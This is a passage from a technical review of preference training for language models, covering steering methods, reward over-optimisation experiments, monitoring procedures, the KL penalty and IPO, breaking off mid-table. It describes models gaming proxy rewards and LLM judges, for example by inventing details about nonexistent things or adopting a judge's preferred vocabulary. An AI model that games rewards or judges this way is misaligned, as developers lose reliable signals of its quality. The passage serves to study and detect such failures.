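Castillo and colleagues report that steering has a stronger effect on Mancelle-3B than on an instruction-tuned Pythia model of similar size, and that it better withstands prompts written to counteract it. Compared with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Mancelle-3B's steering was competitive and its resistance to such prompts much higher, with less than 5% of the training tokens. Because the models also differ in data and training, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of architecture. A 400-million-parameter version also outperformed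 a conventional model of matching size and training recipe, which is better evidence that the separate channel itself helps. It is unknown whether the advantage holds at the size of commercial models, and testing this would require pretraining a model of that size from scratch.

Developers of these methods measured control in different ways, from character counts to judged style, so their results don't support a ranking. Their requirements are easier to compare:

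| Method | What training needs | What the user sets | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | Answers with attribute scores, plus a larger unscored set | A score for each attribute | A short string of extra tokens |
| Rewards-in-Context | Answers with several reward scores | Preferences among rewards | A few extra tokens |
| Directional preference alignment | Several rewards | Preferences among rewards | One model for all users |
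| Conditional language policies | Several rewards | A weight for each reward | One model, with weights fed into its attention layers |
| Merged weights | One trained model for each reward | Proportions for averaging | Normal generation, but a different merged model for each setting |
| DIAL | Prompts and written instructions | An instruction and its strength | 1–4% lower throughput |
| Control tokens | Text segments marked good or bad | The good or bad token | An extra token for each segment |
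| Conditional pretraining | A pretraining corpus labelled with features | Features, or a description of the behaviour | An extra encoder that reads the labels |

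## Measuring over-optimisation

Training raises a proxy reward, which may be a reward model's score, an implicit reward or a predicted attribute. Checking whether the answers also improve requires a second measure that training does not optimise. Human judgement is the natural choice, but tracing a whole curve of answer quality would require many comparisons at each of dozens of points, so most experiments on over-optimisation use a stronger model instead.

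### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, established the design that these experiments follow. They used the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They created 100,000 synthetic comparisons by sampling pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts from the policy and marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside 10% of the comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold reward model.

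At first the two scores rose together. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. To describe the curves, the team used the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, as the measure of distance. If the starting policy's average gold reward is set at zero, the gold reward follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

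Here α describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain. The team fitted this β to each curve, and it is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty. In this setup, adding one acted much like stopping early.

For best-of-n, the distance depends only on the number of samples:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

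This slightly overstates the distance if the samples often repeat. For the egg example with four samples, it gives 0.64 nats, while the true distance was 0.56.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2.5$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or best-of-n sampling with about 1,400 samples. The peak reward is $\alpha^2/(4\beta) = 1.25$.

| Samples | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
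|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,407 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these numbers, 16 samples achieve about four-fifths of the maximum gain, and going from 100 to 1,407 samples adds only 0.07. The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping somewhat early loses little.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, which makes the best stopping point harder to predict. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence ($d^2$) of 7.4 nats to one of 20 nats. The formula also has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so the team doubts that it holds for very small distances.

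The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. They found no comparably good formula for the proxy score.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could be optimised further against them and reached higher gold rewards. Policy size mattered less, though the comparison covered only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for both.

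PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same gain, and over-optimisation also began at a greater distance. The KL value at which gold reward peaks under one procedure therefore doesn't predict where it peaks under another. The two procedures looked much more alike when the team plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of distance.

### Why the gold reward falls

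Some loss is unavoidable with any imperfect score. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only 1 point above average on the gold reward. Selecting for even higher proxy scores still helps, because on average the gold reward rises by half as much as the proxy. Such noise can explain why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy, but not why it falls.

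Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

One of their examples shows how this looks for a single prompt. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a small proxy chose the best of more and more samples:

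| Samples | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts. The last row also shows the method's main weakness, since the gold model scores the pothole higher although most people would surely choose the sponge. An experiment with a gold model measures how far the proxy's scores depart from the gold model's. It can't detect errors that both models share or places where the original raters' choices misrepresent what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Their results probably understate over-optimisation as a person would see it.

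### How the amount of data moves the peak

The threshold of about 2,000 comparisons mentioned earlier comes from this study. It held for reward models of every size, and policies optimised against reward models trained on fewer comparisons hardly improved. Above the threshold, more data raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation.

The team checked whether the small datasets had given the reward models too few training steps. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered it to 0.684, with no change in the gold reward. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons takes the same number of steps as those four passes, but lowered the loss to 0.655 and did substantially better. Repeating a small dataset is therefore no substitute for collecting more comparisons. The synthetic labels were perfectly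 consistent, whereas real raters disagree, so a human dataset may well need more than 2,000 comparisons.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied the same question in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, used best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach. This maximum grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. By that formula, going from 6,000 to 60,000 comparisons adds about 87% as much gold reward as going from 600 to 6,000, but requires ten times as many new labels.

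For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. The pattern also held when the team added realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels. However, each prompt in these experiments had 300 comparisons, so the team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts. The smallest set covered only two prompts, so some of the benefit of more data may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of labels.

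### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it is not obvious that it should over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC. The three methods apply different losses to the same quantity, the margin $m$ between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers:

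| Method | Loss | Effect once the margin reaches 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | Still widens it, but weakly |
| IPO | $(m-1)^2$ | Pushes it back towards 1 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | Leaves it alone |

They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. For each size and method, they tried seven values of β, again the coefficient that limits drift. Each run made one pass through the data, and they tested four intermediate checkpoints as well as the final one. In place of the gold reward, they used GPT-4 to compare the model's summaries of 256 unseen posts with those in the dataset.

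With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with loose constraints did best after about 25% of the epoch, or roughly 23,000 pairs, and then got worse as the policy drifted further. The timing is approximate because there were so few checkpoints, but it shows that over-optimisation can occur within a single pass through a dataset. A smaller test with Gemma 2 on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data showed similar trends.

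IPO drifted less than the other two and was less prone to over-optimisation, which fits its fixed target for the margin. The smallest model drifted furthest and began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest hardly got worse when trained with IPO. In the experiments with separate reward models, the policy's size had made little difference. The contrast makes sense because in direct alignment the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model.

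The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in $d$, the form used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. A win rate from 256 prompts has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the data reliably show only the general shape of the curve, not which of these two formulas is right.

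Training runs report the training loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward (how often it ranks the chosen answer higher) by default, but neither predicted the win rate within each model size. Across all IPO runs, higher accuracy did go with better summaries, but only because larger models did better on both. Google DeepMind's comparison of offline and online training, described earlier, found much the same for accuracy.

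Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the gap described earlier, that preference pairs do not determine the probability of unjudged answers. They illustrated this with a small recurrent network that chose among three actions at each step. They fine-tuned it on three sequences of actions, then trained it on a single preference between two of them, an extreme case of poor coverage. All three losses shifted a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data.

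### The pattern in 2026

Over-optimisation persists with newer models and rewards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls the pattern remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a clear example from ordinary GRPO training, the baseline for their proposed remedy. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with rewards based on rubrics rather than preference pairs. GPT-4o mini checked each answer against written criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on a separate set of 1,000 health questions with criteria written by doctors. GPT-4o mini graded these answers to give the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, graded them to give the gold score.

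The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. Over the run, the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. The same happened with smaller models and with science questions:

| Model | Medical, best gold score | Medical, average over steps 400–600 | Science, best gold score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
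| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

The largest model's medical score fell by only three points, in a single run, and the fall is counted from the best of 30 measurements, which was probably slightly lucky. The falls in science are far too large for luck to explain. By then the training reward averaged about 95%, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was succeeding.

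The size of the gap alone means little, because GPT-4o mini may just give higher scores. Yang and colleagues note that a fixed difference in strictness would shift a whole curve up or down, so it could not make the gold curve fall while the proxy curve rose. This pattern could still arise if the gold judge's errors changed with the policy's style. They therefore also read the late answers and found them full of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which is more consistent with a real decline.

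Over-optimisation does not always end in a fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used reward models trained on preference pairs, as in ordinary RLHF, with policies and proxies of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Their gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models. They put all the scores on a common scale and calculated the share of the proxy's gain that the gold reward did not match:

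$$\text{unmatched share} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}$$

If the proxy rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.2, 40% of the proxy's rise is unmatched. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, this unmatched share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the policy and the proxy. The gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, which the team attributes to the penalty. In one run, the unmatched share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end.

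A plateau can still hide a large change in behaviour. The team asked each model neutral factual questions, and also asked about some 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist:

| Policy | Reward model used in training | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
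| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None yet | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave high scores to confident detail, and the Llama reward model gave high scores to answers that explained at length how to look something up. Each policy learned the habit that its reward model scored more highly. The ordinary prompts used to measure the gold reward rarely included questions of this kind, so a developer who tracked only the average gold reward would have missed both changes.

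### A monitoring procedure

To adapt these experiments to a real training run, a developer can set aside prompts before training starts, including some unlike the training prompts, and save the starting model's answers to them as a baseline. Training must never use these prompts. Direct methods can peak within the first quarter of an epoch, so the developer should save the first checkpoints early and close together.

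At each checkpoint, an independent judge, meaning a model not used in training, compares the policy's new answers with the baseline, judging each pair in both orders. The judge should come from a different family than the policy. Wang and colleagues found that reward models scored answers from their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than other reward models did. That advantage did not grow during training, so it distorts the level of a curve more than its direction. Yang and colleagues could afford a gold judge that cost about 20 times as much as the training judge because it graded only occasional checkpoints.

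The two curves should be plotted separately. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the gap between them depends on the units, since adding a constant to the proxy widens the gap without changing which answers the proxy favours.

An independent judge can share the reward model's weaknesses, such as a bias towards long answers or a confident tone. It can also reward familiar wording. Wahi reports an example in which changing a prompt so that a system used a judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, without making the system more precise at identifying defects. Even good judges don't always match the gold reward; the two that Wang and colleagues used did so on about 86% of pairs.

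**Human spot checks.** People are the best check on errors that models share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts because a high reward-model score is not enough. The win rate against the baseline has a margin of error of about ten percentage points with 100 blind comparisons, and about five with 400. A small sample is therefore better for discovering what has changed than for measuring how much. It can usefully include the answers with the highest proxy scores, those on which the two judges disagree most, and answers to a few questions that have no true answer.

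Human evaluation of a random sample can miss rare failures. If one answer in a hundred is harmful, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Raters also have the weaknesses that misled the reward model, so they need time and the means to check facts.

A sudden rise in KL divergence is an early warning of over-optimisation, but a policy can also drift harmlessly, and a small change can do a lot of damage. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a GRPO run on legal reasoning that did not use a preference-based reward. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, when the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. That sample is small, but on a larger set of 320 questions, accuracy at the end of training was 43 percentage points below the starting model's.

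Some software logs the average divergence per token rather than the total for the whole answer. An average of 0.007 nats per token adds up to about 2 nats over a 300-token answer. Developers should check which figure their software logs, and compare it only between runs that calculate it the same way.

Answer length is easy to track by recording the average number of tokens and the share of answers that reach the length limit. In Yang and colleagues' science runs, every answer from the baseline 8-billion-parameter model hit the limit late in training. Comparing answers of similar length shows whether a rising win rate depends on longer answers.

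Steady answer length does not rule out over-optimisation, though. Wang and colleagues could associate only 14% to 30% of the unmatched gain with length, even though answers in one setting grew from 218 to 847 tokens. In the direct alignment experiments, policies still over-optimised with a length-corrected loss. Formatting is worth counting separately because it became more common between supervised fine-tuning and DPO in all three series of open models that Wang and colleagues examined, including Olmo 3.

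**Diversity.** A policy that has learned a template will repeat it across prompts, which makes its answers less diverse. The usual measure of diversity is entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token at a time. Entropy is noisy from step to step, so Yang and colleagues averaged it over 300 steps. Reading several answers to the same prompt, or counting the most common opening phrases, can reveal a template more directly. Some loss of diversity is normal, since training is supposed to concentrate probability on better answers. Varied answers also don't rule out over-optimisation, because a model that invents facts can invent different ones each time.

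**Log-probabilities of chosen answers.** In direct alignment these often fall, and a fall is easy to misread. If the reference model has learned to imitate the chosen answers, they resemble samples from it, so their average log-ratio is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

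A KL divergence is never negative, so the average can only fall as the policy moves away. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first improved as the average fell and then declined, so a moderate fall is part of normal training. A steep fall is a reason to check what the model now writes, because one cannot tell from the log-probabilities of the stored answers where the lost probability went.

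**Checkpoint selection.** The last checkpoint is often not the best, and the highest-scoring one may not be either, because scores are noisy. Suppose 30 checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50%, and a judge tests each on 256 prompts. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 56%. For this reason, Wang and colleagues smoothed their curves before looking for the peak. A developer can do the same by averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints, then test the leading few on fresh prompts and have people compare them. If two are too close to separate, the earlier one has usually drifted less from the starting model.

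Stopping at the first dip is risky for the same reason, and because some curves fall before they rise. Wahi cites work on inference-time selection showing that, under certain conditions, true quality can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. It is safer to save every checkpoint, continue training until the decline is clear, and then return to the best checkpoint. But this can only select among the policies that training produced, so if an unwanted behaviour appeared before the average score peaked, the chosen checkpoint will have it too.

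## Setting the penalty for leaving the reference model

The KL penalty limits over-optimisation during training, to an extent that depends on β, while going back to an earlier checkpoint limits it after it has happened.

### The effect of β

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference model gives the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and their rewards are 0 and 1. By the closed-form solution, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the second answer by $e^{1/\beta}$:

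| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the second answer | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.15 | 0.01 nats |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.07 nats |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 0.41 nats |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.94 | 1.96 nats |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 2.30 nats |

Halving β squares the multiplier, so most of the change happens within a narrow range of β. At β = 1 the better answer is still less likely than the other, while at β = 0.1 the reference model's probabilities hardly matter. The same numbers apply if the second answer is no better than the first but the reward model overrates it by 1.

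Only the ratio of reward to β affects the result, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models that rank all answers identically but spread their scores differently therefore need different values of β.

### Choosing a value

Developers usually choose β by training with several values and comparing the results. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compares values for DPO, IPO and KTO on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The researchers measured each run's KL divergence and had GPT-4 score answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. The best trade-off between KL divergence and score came at β = 0.05 for DPO and KTO, and at 0.01 for IPO.

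Another approach is for the developer to choose a target distance from the reference model and let the software adjust β during training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this as a common practice. The software raises β when the policy is further from the reference model than the target and lowers it when the policy is closer, so the developer doesn't need to know the scale of the rewards.

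It is also possible to estimate the distance before training. Averaging the logarithm of the closed form over the optimal policy's answers gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{\beta} - \log Z$$

With two answers and β = 1, this is 0.232 − 0.159, or about 0.07 nats. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to estimate both terms from answers sampled from the starting model, so a developer can score one batch and calculate the distance for any β. The estimate is less reliable when β is small, because a few high-scoring samples get nearly all the weight.

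### Why values do not transfer

The same β can restrain a policy strongly under one loss and weakly under another. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, explain this by writing DPO, IPO and SLiC as different functions $f(\beta\rho)$ of the same quantity,

$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

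This is the margin between the implicit rewards before multiplying by β. Close to the reference model, where ρ is small, a smooth loss is approximately a quadratic curve whose lowest point is at

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\beta}\left|\frac{f'(0)}{f''(0)}\right|$$

For DPO the minimum is at $2/\beta$, and for IPO's loss in the form $(\beta\rho - 1)^2$ it is at $1/\beta$. With β = 0.1, DPO initially pushes ρ towards about 20 and IPO pushes it towards 10. SLiC's loss is a straight line at this point, so it has no minimum and does not restrain ρ until the margin reaches its threshold.

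The notation is also confusing, because the original IPO paper defines β so that the target is $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 in this example. Under that definition, DPO with β = 0.05 should initially resemble IPO with β = 0.0125. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best values were close to this prediction, at 0.05 for DPO and 0.01 for IPO. However, they tried only a few values, and the approximation fails further from the reference model.

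When Tang and colleagues tuned β separately for each loss, the losses had similar trade-offs between drift and quality. A comparison that uses one β for every method may therefore mostly measure which method that value suits.

### The penalty as early stopping

It is less clear whether the penalty produces a better policy than early stopping does. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a proxy reward model of the same size, using a range of KL penalties. The gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. A penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much as early stopping would. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, with no measurable gain in gold reward. Because this widened the gap between the two rewards, the team left the penalty out of its other experiments.

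The researchers warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they had mostly used PPO's default settings. Even in the runs without a penalty, PPO's limit on each update slowed drift from the starting model. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

Later evidence is mixed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that optimising a proxy instead of the gold reward loses more when the proxy's errors are larger or β is smaller. The proof supports limiting drift, but stopping a run early also does this. In the length-only experiments on Llama-7B described earlier, removing the penalty lowered the win rate, though stopping that run sooner might have prevented the drop.

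In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) review methods that work without a reference model, including some for verifiable rewards. They conclude that the penalty is a design choice that depends on the task, and that some tasks do not need it.

One unpenalised run with frequent checkpoints passes through many distances from the reference model, whereas a sweep over β needs a full run for each value. However, a penalised run tends to settle at some distance, so exactly when it is stopped matters less.

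### When one answer always wins

Azar, Rowland and colleagues showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that the penalty in DPO can lose its effect entirely. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. The gap is 1.4 if the first answer wins 80% of comparisons, 4.6 if it wins 99%, 6.9 if it wins 99.9%, and infinite if it wins every time. An infinite gap stays infinite when divided by β, the penalty's weight, so the optimal policy never gives the losing answer, however large β is and however strongly the reference model favoured that answer.

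An answer can win all of its recorded comparisons even when people disagree about it. If 80% of raters prefer an answer, three randomly chosen raters will all prefer it 51% of the time. Many datasets record only one verdict for each pair, so every chosen answer has won all of its comparisons.

RLHF fits its reward model with the same loss as DPO, but Azar and colleagues argue that an imperfect fit keeps the KL penalty effective. Developers regularise the reward model and train it for a limited time, so the gap between the rewards it gives the two answers stays finite. DPO has no separate reward model to provide this protection.

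A real DPO run does not reach the extreme solution either, because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. At a margin of 5, a pair's gradient weight is below 1% of its maximum. But β then no longer determines the final policy, which depends on the learning rate, the length of training and how updates on one pair affect others.

### How IPO sets a finite margin

IPO (identity preference optimisation), which Azar and colleagues propose as a remedy, replaces the unbounded reward with the probability that an answer beats another one drawn from the data:

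$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[p(y\succ\mu)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here μ is the distribution of answers in the data. The closed-form solution applies with this probability as the reward, so for any two answers the optimal policy satisfies

$$\rho = \frac{p(y\succ\mu) - p(y'\succ\mu)}{\beta}$$

Neither probability can exceed 1, so ρ can never exceed $1/\beta$.

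The developer doesn't know these probabilities, but each comparison is a noisy measurement of them. Azar and colleagues prove that fitting ρ to the raw verdicts by least squares gives the same solution on average. Each pair counts once in each order. With the winner first, the verdict is 1 and the target for ρ is $1/\beta$. With the loser first, the verdict and the target are both 0. The two squared errors add up to

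$$\left(\rho-\frac{1}{\beta}\right)^2 + \rho^2 = 2\left(\rho-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{2\beta^2}$$

The last term does not depend on the policy. Dropping it and the factor of 2 leaves the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\rho-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

As noted earlier, this squared loss pulls the policy back once the margin passes its target, here $1/(2\beta)$. Suppose the second answer in the opening example, with a reference probability of 0.1, wins every comparison with the first:

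| β | Second answer's probability at DPO's optimum | At IPO's optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.94 |

IPO is derived without the Bradley-Terry model, so it does not require a single reward to explain all the raters' choices. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites an experiment on a synthetic bandit, a toy problem with a few possible choices, in which DPO tended to overfit and IPO could avoid it.

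### What the fixed margin costs

IPO sets the same target for every pair, whether the preference is slight or overwhelming. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that, compared with a loss that fits the true reward gap, this pushes the responses in near-ties too far apart and keeps those in clear wins too close together. Labels are also most likely to be wrong for near-ties.

A fixed margin can also be too small to reverse the reference model's ranking. With β = 0.1, the target of 5 raises the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by a factor of about 148. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by a factor of 1,000, a policy with zero loss still favours it by a factor of about seven. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves the general condition under which this happens. The penalty is partly intended to have this effect, but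 it means that zero loss does not guarantee correct rankings.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO's restraint applies to the ratio between two answers, not to either answer's own probability. Both answers can become much less likely while ρ stays exactly on target, so IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement or a shift towards answers that nobody judged.

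IPO's optimum also depends on which answers the developer collected, a dependence that *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses. Suppose answer A beats answer B 60% of the time, and both always beat a bad answer, C. If the data contain only A and B in equal numbers, their chances of beating an answer drawn at random from the data are 0.55 and 0.45, a gap of 0.10. If 90% of the answers are C and the rest are split equally between A and B, the chances are 0.955 and 0.945, a gap of only 0.01. With rater preferences unchanged, adding bad answers therefore weakens the policy's preference for A over B.

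Neither DPO nor IPO is clearly better on real tasks. Gorbatovski and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 18.2% with DPO and 14.4% with IPO on AlpacaEval 2, a test that compares answers while correcting for length. On Arena-Hard, IPO scored higher, at 17.8% against 15.9%. IPO's main benefit is that β still controls how far the model moves from the reference model when preferences are one-sided.

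### Rare answers with enormous rewards

Even a penalty that works as intended may not protect quality. Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as the sum of true quality and an error, and ask what a policy can gain while staying close to the reference model. The result depends on how often the reference model produces answers for which this error is extreme.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. Suppose the policy copies the reference model except that a share $1/t$ of its answers come from those that score above $t$. The average reward rises by about 1 or more, because a reward of at least $t$ arrives once in every $t$ answers. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare these answers were before. In the table, the probability of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$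 in the light-tailed one:

| $t$ | Share of answers scoring above $t$ after the change | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 nats | 0.99 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 1.00 nats |

With a heavy tail, the penalty approaches zero, so the policy can reach any average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. If true quality is light-tailed, its average can hardly change that close to the reference model, so the extra reward comes from the errors. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A chi-squared penalty, covered in the next section, would grow with $t$ in this example instead of vanishing.

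They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero raises the optimal policy's quality without limit.

It matters a great deal whether a reward model's errors are independent of answer quality. Suppose a reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, and none are heavy-tailed. Yet the highest scores go mostly to mediocre answers, so selecting strongly for reward brings quality back to the average.

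#### Evidence from two reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were approximately normal, and so light-tailed. So were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random token sequences were light-tailed.

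Random sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring one was extremely unlikely under Llama. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the starting model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

These tests found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart, but they covered only two reward models, both now old, and searched a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the reward, not of its errors, although a light-tailed reward makes light-tailed errors likely. The independence assumption seems to be false in practice, because if it held, these light-tailed reward models should not produce the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the fall is that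 answers with large errors tend to be bad.

The policies in the proof are also only one way to obtain a high reward, and real training may never find them. But adjusting β to hold the KL divergence at a target does not protect against them. If a policy can raise its reward by making rare exploits more extreme without increasing the KL divergence, using the limited divergence to produce better answers adds little reward by comparison.

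A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but it can introduce other errors if the real stakes are unbounded. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, which would be penalised equally for a large loss and an enormous one.

### Moving the reference model

The reference model can be updated during training, as in the trust-region methods of Gorbatovski and colleagues. A soft update averages the policy's parameters into the reference model's at every step, with weight α. A hard update replaces the reference model with a copy of the policy every τ steps.

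The reason is that DPO's loss becomes flatter as the margin grows. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this makes it hard to correct a policy once it has begun to make the chosen answers less likely. Resetting the reference model returns the margin to zero, where the loss curves most. In the small sequence problem that Rafailov and colleagues used to demonstrate over-optimisation, both kinds of update reduced the probability that DPO gave to sequences outside the data.

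They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, after supervised fine-tuning, on UltraFeedback pairs:

| Method and test | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
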